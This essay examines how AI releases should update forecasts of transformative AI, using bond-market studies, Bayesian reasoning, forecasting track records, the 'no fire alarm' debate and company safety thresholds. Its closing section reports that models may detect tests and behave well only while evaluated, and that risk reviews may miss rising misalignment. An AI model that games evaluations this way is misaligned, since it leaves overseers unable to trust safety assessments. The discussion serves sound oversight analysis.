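Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested whether AI news moves bond yields. Their July 2026 revision examined US government bonds around 30 release dates, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it now and holds it to the end, and it falls when the price rises. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. If the releases had made investors expect faster growth or a catastrophe, yields should have risen.

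To test whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. With 15 trading days on each side of a release, and allowing for the many bonds they tested, they calculated that a movement this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

They then divided the releases by whether the forecast date for general AI moved closer or further away on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and showed no clear change around the other 13. The results changed little when any single release was dropped, even GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

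The main weakness is that the releases are so close together. Sixteen were in 2025, and their 31-day windows (the release day and 15 days on each side) total 496 days, in a year with about 250 trading days. The researchers used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but this requires assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up.

The result also depends on which models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) studied 47 models, 23 of which were open, meaning anyone could download them. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases, rose by about 0.1 around open ones, and hardly changed when he combined the two. He found no meaningful difference by model quality or by the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved. Andrews and Farboodi report that their own results were similar when they added Meta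 and DeepSeek, which released open models. With so few events, both patterns could be due to chance.

If the fall in yields is real, the simple theory oddly implies that AI releases made investors expect either slower growth in consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, meaning a catastrophe or an end to scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to about 1.5 and 2.9 points. For the chance of an extreme outcome to fall that far, investors in 2022 must have put it at 2.9% or more a year, which is hard to reconcile with the low rates that Chow and colleagues observed. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call the model's assumptions implausible.

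Yields could also fall on good news about AI for other reasons. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models an economy in which the gains go mostly to shareholders, while those who set the price of safe bonds may become poorer. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, whereas the simple formula predicts a large rise. A related theory is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and so push rates down.

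In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron question whether falling yields mean that investors expect less growth. They suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, which could lower yields. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this in the cost of insuring against a US default, which showed no strong pattern around releases.

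These theories also weaken the original argument from low interest rates. If growth can be fast while rates are low, low rates are poor evidence that investors think transformative AI is far off. Share prices do not settle this question either, because around these 30 releases the S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around random dates.

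## What release-day verdicts are worth in forecasts of transformative AI

Share prices and bond yields don't establish how near transformative AI is, so forecasters have to judge for themselves how much a release should change their estimates. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to identify what they would need to know.

### Bayes' rule applied to a release

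The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance of transformative AI within ten years, and thinks commentators are three times as likely to call a new release a breakthrough if transformative AI is that near as if it is not. When commentators call a release a breakthrough, the forecaster's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.75, a probability of 43%.

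Nobody has measured that ratio of three, which depends on how much more often people would praise releases if transformative AI were near than if it were far off. Precision, the share of praised systems that prove consequential, can't substitute for it, because consequential systems would keep appearing even if transformative AI were fifty years away. Each row below starts from an estimate of 20%.

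| Chance of praise if transformative AI is near | Chance of praise if it is not | Likelihood ratio of praise | Estimate after praise | Estimate after no praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 43% | 3% |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | 43% | 16% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% | 11% |

The bottom row is probably closest to the flagship releases of large laboratories, since somebody calls almost every such release a breakthrough. In that row, praise raises the estimate by only one point. A poor reception lowers it by nine points, but only if people are reacting to the model's abilities, and GPT-5's name and a faulty router contributed a lot to its reception. Forecasters can get a higher ratio by listening to people who seldom praise anything. Jensen Huang announced the arrival of AGI twice in 2026, so forecasters would learn almost nothing from a third announcement by him.

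Commentators' mistakes also make verdicts less informative. Suppose 30% of major releases are real capability jumps if transformative AI is near, and 15% are if it is not. A forecaster who starts with a 20% estimate that it is near, and knows that a release is a jump, could raise that estimate to 33%, because a jump is twice as likely if transformative AI is near. But if commentators hail 80% of real jumps and 40% of other releases, they will praise 52% of releases if transformative AI is near and 46% if it is not. Praise is then only 1.13 times as likely if transformative AI is near, so it raises the estimate from 20% to only 22%.

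Benchmark results a few weeks later can recover much of what is lost. In this example, the verdict is useful only as evidence of whether there was a jump. A forecaster who has good measurements should therefore use them instead of the verdict, since using both would count the same jump twice.

### Ten commentators repeating one another

If ten commentators independently praised a release, and each verdict had a likelihood ratio of three, a forecaster could multiply the odds that transformative AI is near by three ten times. The combined factor of 59,049 would raise a 20% estimate to 99.99%. If nine of them repeated the first, the correct factor would still be three, and the estimate would rise only to 43%. The correct factor for each additional commentator is how much likelier that person's praise is if transformative AI is near than if it is not, given what the others have already said.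 Real commentators fall between these extremes, because they see the same demonstrations and read one another.

On November 5, 2026, for example, METR published its assessment that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The next day, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues called the assessment the biggest single source of their shift to earlier dates. Davidson made a "strong update" in the same direction in *Updates from METR report* (2026), and Mowshowitz noted that many others had too.

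These responses are much closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Cotra works at METR, though not on this assessment, and thanked Lifland and one of Lifland's co-authors for comments.

 

All of them also relied on the same redacted public version, and METR notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Their agreement still has some value, because several careful readers would probably have caught a plain mistake in the reasoning, but they could not check the evidence that had been removed.

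### Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered his forecasts thirteen days after OpenAI released GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 20, 2025), he cut his probability that AI would be able to do all of AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The first change lowers the odds from 0.33 to 0.18, so he treated the evidence as about half as likely if AI would reach that level by the start of 2029 as if it would not.

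He was judging more than one model. Early in 2025 he had thought that a large increase in trial-and-error training might produce a time horizon of eight hours by that summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, faster than the long-run 210 days, but without a very large jump. He thought that for AI research to be automated by 2029, models would probably have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. Horizons would have to double every 96 days to get there, and he gave that a 25% chance. Even then, he expected AI to take more than another year to replace research engineers, and perhaps three to eighteen months more to do the rest of the work.

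One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single release, since OpenAI might have wanted a model that was cheap to run more than an impressive one. The objection is weaker because he relied on a year of measurements rather than on GPT-5's reviews. His forecast was less successful. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days over the following two years, but Kinniment and colleagues later put the doubling time at about 110 days.

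By the spring of 2026 he had revised his estimate again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the chance of automation by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, or perhaps 26% on a strict definition. This second revision almost exactly cancelled the first, which is not in itself a sign of bad forecasting. Sound estimates should move in both directions, because forecasters who can tell which way they will next revise an estimate should already have revised it.

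Greenblatt's reasons also show how several releases can be stronger evidence than one. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both beat his expectations, but he did not think this alone justified changing his forecast much, because some models are bound to beat expectations. Then Opus 4.6 beat them again. Suppose half of all releases would do this well if progress had sped up, and a quarter would if it had not. One such result would be twice as likely if progress had sped up, and two independent ones would be four times as likely. Successive models from the same company are not fully independent, so the true figure would be lower.

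He had also tested the models himself, by setting AI agents to work on two very large software projects and a harder research task. On the software projects, they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful human work. They could keep going because they could easily check their progress and fix mistakes. They made much less progress on the research task, mainly because they were poor at finding good ideas and choosing among them. He learned more from these trials about what the models could and could not do than he would have from other people's verdicts.

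### Mathematics as evidence about AI research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast in November 2026. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

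AI's results in mathematics were a major reason. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from school competitions, and two years later one had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Patel argues that they did this by working persistently and connecting known ideas well, and that AI research rewards the same strengths. A long list of settled conjectures is of limited use to mathematicians, who want to understand their subject, but an AI company benefits from any recipe that makes training more efficient, even if nobody understands why it works.

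The proofs are correct, so the disagreement is about the likelihood ratio. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but a laboratory may need an expensive experiment to test a new training method. Greenblatt wrote in the spring that most research at AI companies is either expensive to check or depends on good judgment. If he is right, AI could have done this well in mathematics even if automated AI research is still many years away, so the ratio is modest.

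Patel also cites evidence about AI research. OpenAI reported that the top 10% of its researchers by AI use increased their coding-agent use from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures are more relevant than proofs, but the companies chose what to measure, and spending can rise sevenfold without a proportional rise in discoveries.

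Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil doubts that AI can keep speeding up its own development with a fixed supply of chips and data, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The two men's odds are 0.25 and a little over 1, so one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of about four would bring Erdil close to Kokotajlo's position.

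Erdil may also have come to expect automation sooner. In April 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which would put AGI in 2055. The title isn't a forecast, though, and it may refer to a different milestone.

A former sceptic's opinion can be more informative than that of someone who already agreed. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, recalls spending a year and a half arguing that models' poor ability to learn limited their usefulness. But some sceptics will change their minds after almost any run of good results, and they are more likely to write about it than those who keep their old views.

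### Forecasts that were too low and too high

In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four tests of AI.

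| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. General improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are not independent, and multiplying the four ratios, which gives about 65, would overstate the evidence for trusting the experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in green technology.

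The tournament offers little help in choosing between long-range forecasts. Forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks of the coming century. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. The group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasters, but combining forecasts only cancels errors that differ from person to person. It doesn't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating AI.

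Geoffrey Hinton erred in the other direction. In 2016, four years after AlexNet, he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now" because he thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs became good at finding many kinds of abnormalities in scans. But by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only of image analysis and had been wrong about the timing.

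Hinton was partly right about the capability but wrong about its consequence for the profession. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and hospitals need approval and evidence before they rely on a program. Following his advice would have left American hospitals short of radiologists they could not quickly replace, because training takes about nine years after college. The tournament's forecasters misjudged capability instead, so their error does not offset his. A forecaster who expected every profession to change sooner because of the Olympiad result would risk repeating Hinton's mistake.

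### Accuracy by forecasting method

Larger collections of old forecasts show which methods have worked best. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 forecasts from 16 documents dated 1964 to 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. A forecast counted as correct if the event happened within 30% of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years. By that standard, 35% were correct. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

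| Method | Forecasts checked | Correct | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 1 |

The ranking places trends above expert opinion, but on thin evidence. All the forecasts in the bottom row came from one document. Among the studies that extended numerical trends, a NASA study was right 68% of the time and a United Nations study of agriculture 20%, so the subject may matter as much as the method. Forecasts for more than twenty years ahead did as well as ten-year ones, but the 30% rule allowed them a wider margin of error.

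Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* advises against drawing major conclusions from the study, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In 1978, for example, a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, but the study counted the forecast as wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. Other forecasts were too vague to score fairly, such as a 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Few forecasters said how confident they were, so nobody can tell whether the experts who were wrong had thought their predictions were unlikely to come true.

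Two other studies suggest that trends are most useful for predicting dates and in fields where progress is steady. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Albright (2002) examined a list of technical forecasts from 1967 and judged about 80% of those on computers and communications correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Forecasters in 1967 could already see steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing. AI has had similar trends, which is a reason to rely on them for dates.

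### Trends and changes of regime

Forecasters have good reason to ignore single releases and extend the measured trend. In the tournament, even the combined forecasts did not beat a simple extension of past trends, though partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. In January 2026, Cotra relied mostly on the trend and gave about a one-in-five chance that the longest time horizon would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year. The best models were near that level in November, so the outcome was surprising but within the forecast's range.

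The main objection is that a trend line assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue unchanged. Suppose the doubling time of time horizons suddenly falls from 7 months to 3.5. After *m* months, models will be ahead of the old trend by

*m*/3.5 − *m*/7 = *m*/7 doublings.

Two months after the change, a new model's time horizon would be only 22% above the old trend line, and new models would take seven months to reach twice the predicted horizon. METR's range for Opus 4.6 ran from less than half its central estimate to more than five times it. A forecaster could detect the change sooner from several models than from one, but waiting for clear proof might still mean a delay of half a year.

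In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be making AI progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They then inferred from METR's assessment that AI was having that effect at Anthropic. By November 10, all of them thought an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

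A forecaster who meets such a surprising report has to doubt the report as well as the forecasting model. Suppose METR would report a speed-up that large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The report would then be eight times as likely if the speed-up were real, which raises the probability of a real speed-up from 4% to only 25%. But the 4% came from a forecasting model that may itself be wrong, and someone who started at 20% would end at 67%. How far to revise the probability therefore depends on how much the forecaster trusted the old model, and Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out why theirs had failed.

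One of their simpler calculations extends the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and gives July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty. A forecaster can therefore reach nearly the same answer with a trend line as with a theory of self-improving AI. But extending only the recent pace assumes that the speed-up is real and will last. A line through all the earlier data would give a later date.

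Forecasts based on trends also need an endpoint, and a single release can change a forecaster's view of where it is. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough for him to cut the time horizon he requires from three years to one. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, that change brings the forecast date forward by about six months, even though the trend is the same.

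Forecasters can keep a separate estimate of the chance that the trend has changed. A release far above the trend line should raise that estimate, while one near the line should hardly affect it. AI Impacts found that lasting changes in the rate of progress often coincided with jumps. Direct evidence of a cause, such as measurements of how much research AI is doing inside a laboratory, should raise the estimate further. Praise from commentators should count for much less, because they also hailed breakthroughs in years when the trend was steady.

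## Whether warning signs would be recognised

A forecaster can act alone on a revised estimate, but governments and companies can rarely do much until many people agree that something has changed. They would need a warning sign, an observable event that should raise the estimated probability that dangerous or transformative AI is near, and they would have to recognise it in time. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about AI since the early 2000s, argued that this would not happen, writing that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence.

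### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky's argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to stay calm. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups.

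Yudkowsky attributes this to people not wanting to look frightened. Each student tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, and takes their calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, because most alarms are false. People still leave when an alarm sounds because everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

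Only ten students sat with the actors, so the 10% is one person. Fear of embarrassment may not be the whole explanation. The students who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam, smog or a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In another experiment by the same psychologists, people who heard someone having a seizure in a different room were slower to help if they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did.

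Groups also do better in some real emergencies. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when more people were present. But a fight is easier to recognise than a fire behind a wall, and one brave person may be enough to stop it. Slowing AI development would require many companies and several governments to act, so each one's reluctance matters more.

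### Two claims about AI

Yudkowsky claims that no event short of AGI itself will be clear evidence that AGI is near. He also claims that no event will make it socially safe for people to act as if AGI were near. These claims can be judged separately.

Yudkowsky's main reason for the first claim is that an impressive feat can always be explained either by progress in AI or by the task being easier than people thought. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, observers learned something about progress in AI, but mostly they learned that a computer could play chess using methods of little use elsewhere. The first difficult-sounding tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's methods were more general and changed his estimates as a result, but he accepted that others could reasonably say Go had turned out to be easy.

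Yudkowsky also doubted that experts would notice in time that AGI was close. Fermi and Wilbur Wright had both thought their own achievements unlikely or remote a few years beforehand. Leading AI researchers wrote that they would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when a system seemed truly intelligent in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these conditions would be met only at the very end of AGI's development. He also did not think that most experts' forecasts came from a worked-out model of progress. In a survey of 352 researchers, those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people said 44 years, while those asked about every *occupation* said 121 years.

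He concluded that people should prepare without waiting for a signal. Borrowing an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he wrote that if astronomers saw an alien spaceship that would land in thirty years, nobody would put off thinking about it until the ship was closer.

### Grace's reply

Grace (2021) agrees with about half of this but thinks Yudkowsky is wrong about how people escape danger, including fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when someone in a high-visibility vest told them to.

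Most serious concerns have also grown without an alarm. A few people worry, others look into it, and agreeing becomes less embarrassing with each exchange. Grace's examples are the hole in the ozone layer and early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In both cases, a small number of scientists raised concerns that spread despite opposition. On this account, someone who has seen no decisive sign about AI should follow the evidence as it builds up, rather than act at once on the assumption that no sign will come. They should also allow for the chance that a wish to look calm is making them and those around them too relaxed.

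The examples show that societies can respond without an alarm, but not that they respond quickly. Chemists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, but countries did not sign the treaty protecting it until 1987. Grace admits suspecting that coordinated action on AI will come too late.

### The reaction in 2026

The claim about social pressure has held up poorly. People in powerful positions now say openly that AI may be dangerous, and they need not fear being the only ones to say so. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. On November 30, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of the technology.

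They have not agreed on what to do about it. The bill has not become law, and the British proposal has not been adopted. Much of the public's anger is about other things. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, candidates in the American elections that November campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people because they make hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to promise a pause if everyone else pauses too. Yudkowsky had predicted that any general panic would be about relatively trivial dangers, and although losing a job is not trivial, it is not the danger he had in mind.

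Yudkowsky's claim about evidence has done better, partly because it is hard to refute. Any expert who remains unconvinced counts in its favour. Nobody can reasonably dispute the computer-checked proofs of 2026, yet Erdil and Kokotajlo still disagree widely about what will follow. In 2017 he imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before the end, that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and the debate is now about whether they can choose good research problems.

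Yudkowsky went too far in saying that people would probably stay about equally uncertain until very near the end. Measured trends have given forecasters information, and in November 2026 several of them moved their predicted dates earlier because of it. He could reply that the end is now very near, which some of those forecasters also believe.

In 2021 Peter McCluskey, a blogger and investor, tried to list events that might serve as an alarm, which McCluskey defined as something that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a well-known book on AI's risks. The probabilities McCluskey gave the events were admittedly guesses. Two of the events have since happened. One was a one-year computing budget of around $100 billion, which McCluskey gave a 20% chance of being a valid alarm and a 10% chance of being a false one. Early in 2026 Alphabet, which owns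 Google DeepMind, told investors to expect capital spending of at least $175 billion that year, much of it on computing. The other was investors putting billions of dollars into brand-new AI companies. People discussed both mainly as signs of a boom or a bubble. Both events were easy to foresee and observe, but nobody had agreed beforehand what they would mean.

### Were the signals there before 1979?

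After a disaster, investigators usually find messages that look like warnings. Scholars of intelligence use the term "First Law of Intelligence Failure" for the idea that the warning signs were there and somebody missed them. Kern, Gustafson and Hansen (2026), in *Leveraging data science to investigate intelligence failures*, tested it on the State Department archive that Risi and Sharma had used. They used about 31,000 cables relating to Iran, up to the fall of the Shah's government in February 1979, and about 14,000 relating to Afghanistan, up to the Soviet invasion that December. Both events surprised American officials. For comparison, they used the quiet years from 1973 to the mid-1970s, because no disaster followed and officials had been right not to raise the alarm.

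A language model turned each cable into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that cables with similar meanings had similar numbers. The researchers then looked for two kinds of sign. The first, a "signal in the noise", was a cable very unlike the others sent within the same 90 days. The second was a pattern that emerges only when someone "connects the dots", which they looked for in abrupt changes from month to month in the cables' average meaning or in how widely the cables varied.

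Unusual cables were slightly more common in the first half of the period and did not cluster before the crises. Abrupt changes became more frequent as the crises approached, but they were no larger than some earlier ones. An analyst in 1978 would have seen much the same steady flow of ambiguous reports as one in 1974.

Warnings in individual cables look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. A 1978 cable that now looks like an obvious warning relayed a report that Ayatollah Khomeini, who would soon lead the Iranian revolution, was getting arms from Libya. But cables from 1973 and 1976 had described student unrest in Iran that came to nothing, and an analyst who treated all such reports as signs of revolution would have been wrong for years. Several of the unusual cables about Afghanistan in 1979 were optimistic about Soviet intentions, so noticing them would have made an analyst's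 judgment worse.

The method is crude because a cable can be unusual without mattering. One of the strongest outliers concerned trade in dried apricots. Intelligence analysts also had secret sources that the archive lacks. Kern and colleagues describe the share of unusual cables as roughly constant in one place and as lower before the failures in another. With only two crises and no statistical test, the study can't show that warning signs are generally absent. It does show that finding a prophetic message after a crisis proves little unless someone also counts similar messages from years when nothing happened.

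Even a clear warning can fail to prompt action. On November 9, 1978, the American ambassador in Tehran, William Sullivan, sent a telegram called "Thinking the Unthinkable", which discussed the Shah's possible removal and Khomeini's role in a later government. Washington had not acted on it when the Shah left Iran less than ten weeks later. Analysts who wait become more certain but leave less time to respond. With AI, too, a sign that convinces everyone may come too late to be useful.

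### GPT-5 in Washington

Officials can also take an ordinary event as a sign that there is no danger. GPT-5 disappointed many reviewers in August 2025, and two days after its release David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He reasoned that a rapid take-off would have left one company far ahead, but the leading models had similar abilities. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, wrote that the idea that AGI was imminent had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong.

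Sacks was right that the leading models were close together, and he allowed that this could change. But that shows little about how fast they were all improving. Krishnan's conclusion was much too strong for the evidence. METR's measurement put GPT-5 on the long-run trend, with a wide margin of error. Even Greenblatt, who took the year's results as a reason to expect fully automated AI research later, did not come close to ruling it out by 2029.

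The harm from this mistake is hard to measure, because the officials may have wanted the same policies anyway. For instance, the administration had decided in July, before GPT-5 came out, to let Nvidia resume selling some AI chips to China. But if anyone put off preparing for advanced AI because of GPT-5, they lost time they would soon need. Coding agents became dependable three months after GPT-5's release, and an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after that.

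### The cost of false alarms

People who worry about missing a sign may raise the alarm at every impressive release, and each false alarm can make the next warning less credible. The evidence for this in AI is anecdotal, but there is better data on weather warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Grace recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory for so many fire alarms in quick succession that the last one caused hardly any worry.

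Dangerous releases are probably rare, so if experts also warn about many harmless ones, most of their warnings will be wrong. OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 proved exaggerated, which gave officials who remembered them some reason to discount Anthropic's fears about Mythos, a model it withheld in 2026.

A warning can also look false if people act on it and prevent the harm, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Critics who count every predicted disaster that didn't happen as a false alarm will therefore underrate the people who gave the warnings.

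Even if nine warnings in ten are false, it may be sensible to respond to all of them, provided the response causes little disruption. Evacuating a building takes a few minutes. Stopping the training of a new model for a year could cost its developer billions of dollars, so it calls for much stronger evidence. Testing a model more thoroughly, or restricting who can use it, falls in between. A government that plans several levels of response can act on weak signs without losing credibility.

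### Deciding in advance

Grace points out that people build fire alarms. They decide long before any fire how much smoke should set off the bell and what everyone must do when it rings. Because the rule is set in advance, neither the person who writes it nor the people who follow it need to look frightened. Grace suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable tests, getting respected institutions to agree on what each result should trigger, and publishing how close the models are to those results.

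In AI, such a rule would take the form "if a model reaches this level on this test, the company will do the following". Because the rule is recorded before the result, hindsight can't affect it and nobody can quietly raise the standard afterwards. Yudkowsky tried something similar when he asked a panel of prominent researchers to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences that take common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. That forecast seems to have held, but only just, since language models reached 90% in 2019. The panel also generally agreed that AGI was far away, but that claim could not be scored.

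Large AI companies now have safety frameworks meant to prompt action before a danger is certain. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. The company had not shown that the model was that dangerous.

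The rules work less well when the threshold is vague. Anthropic's policy also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace such a researcher within three months. The employees knew the model well, but their answers were much like other release-day judgments by a developer's staff.

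Companies can also change their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Critics who signed a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety pointed to a larger change, the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Some revision is reasonable, because people who write a threshold years ahead may choose a poor test. But when a company revises a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a poor test or avoiding the threshold. Companies could make this easier by reporting results against both the old and new thresholds.

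### Would anyone notice a rise in risk?

A threshold is also useless if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. The best public evidence on this concerns Anthropic, which publishes its own assessments of the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk of catastrophe from misalignment "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. Neither term comes with a number, so readers can't tell whether the risk had risen, or by how much.

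Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR then reviewed the August assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

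Anthropic acknowledged some of the same problems. Its list of limitations includes the possibilities that dangerous abilities will appear suddenly as models grow, and that models detect tests more often than the company believes. A model that detects a test can behave well for the test, so a good result would be weak evidence about how it behaves at other times.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to restrain it, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees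 of AI companies. The review's criticisms show that METR will publish unwelcome findings. But as long as a company can veto reviews, the absence of a bad one is only weak evidence that reviewers found no problems.

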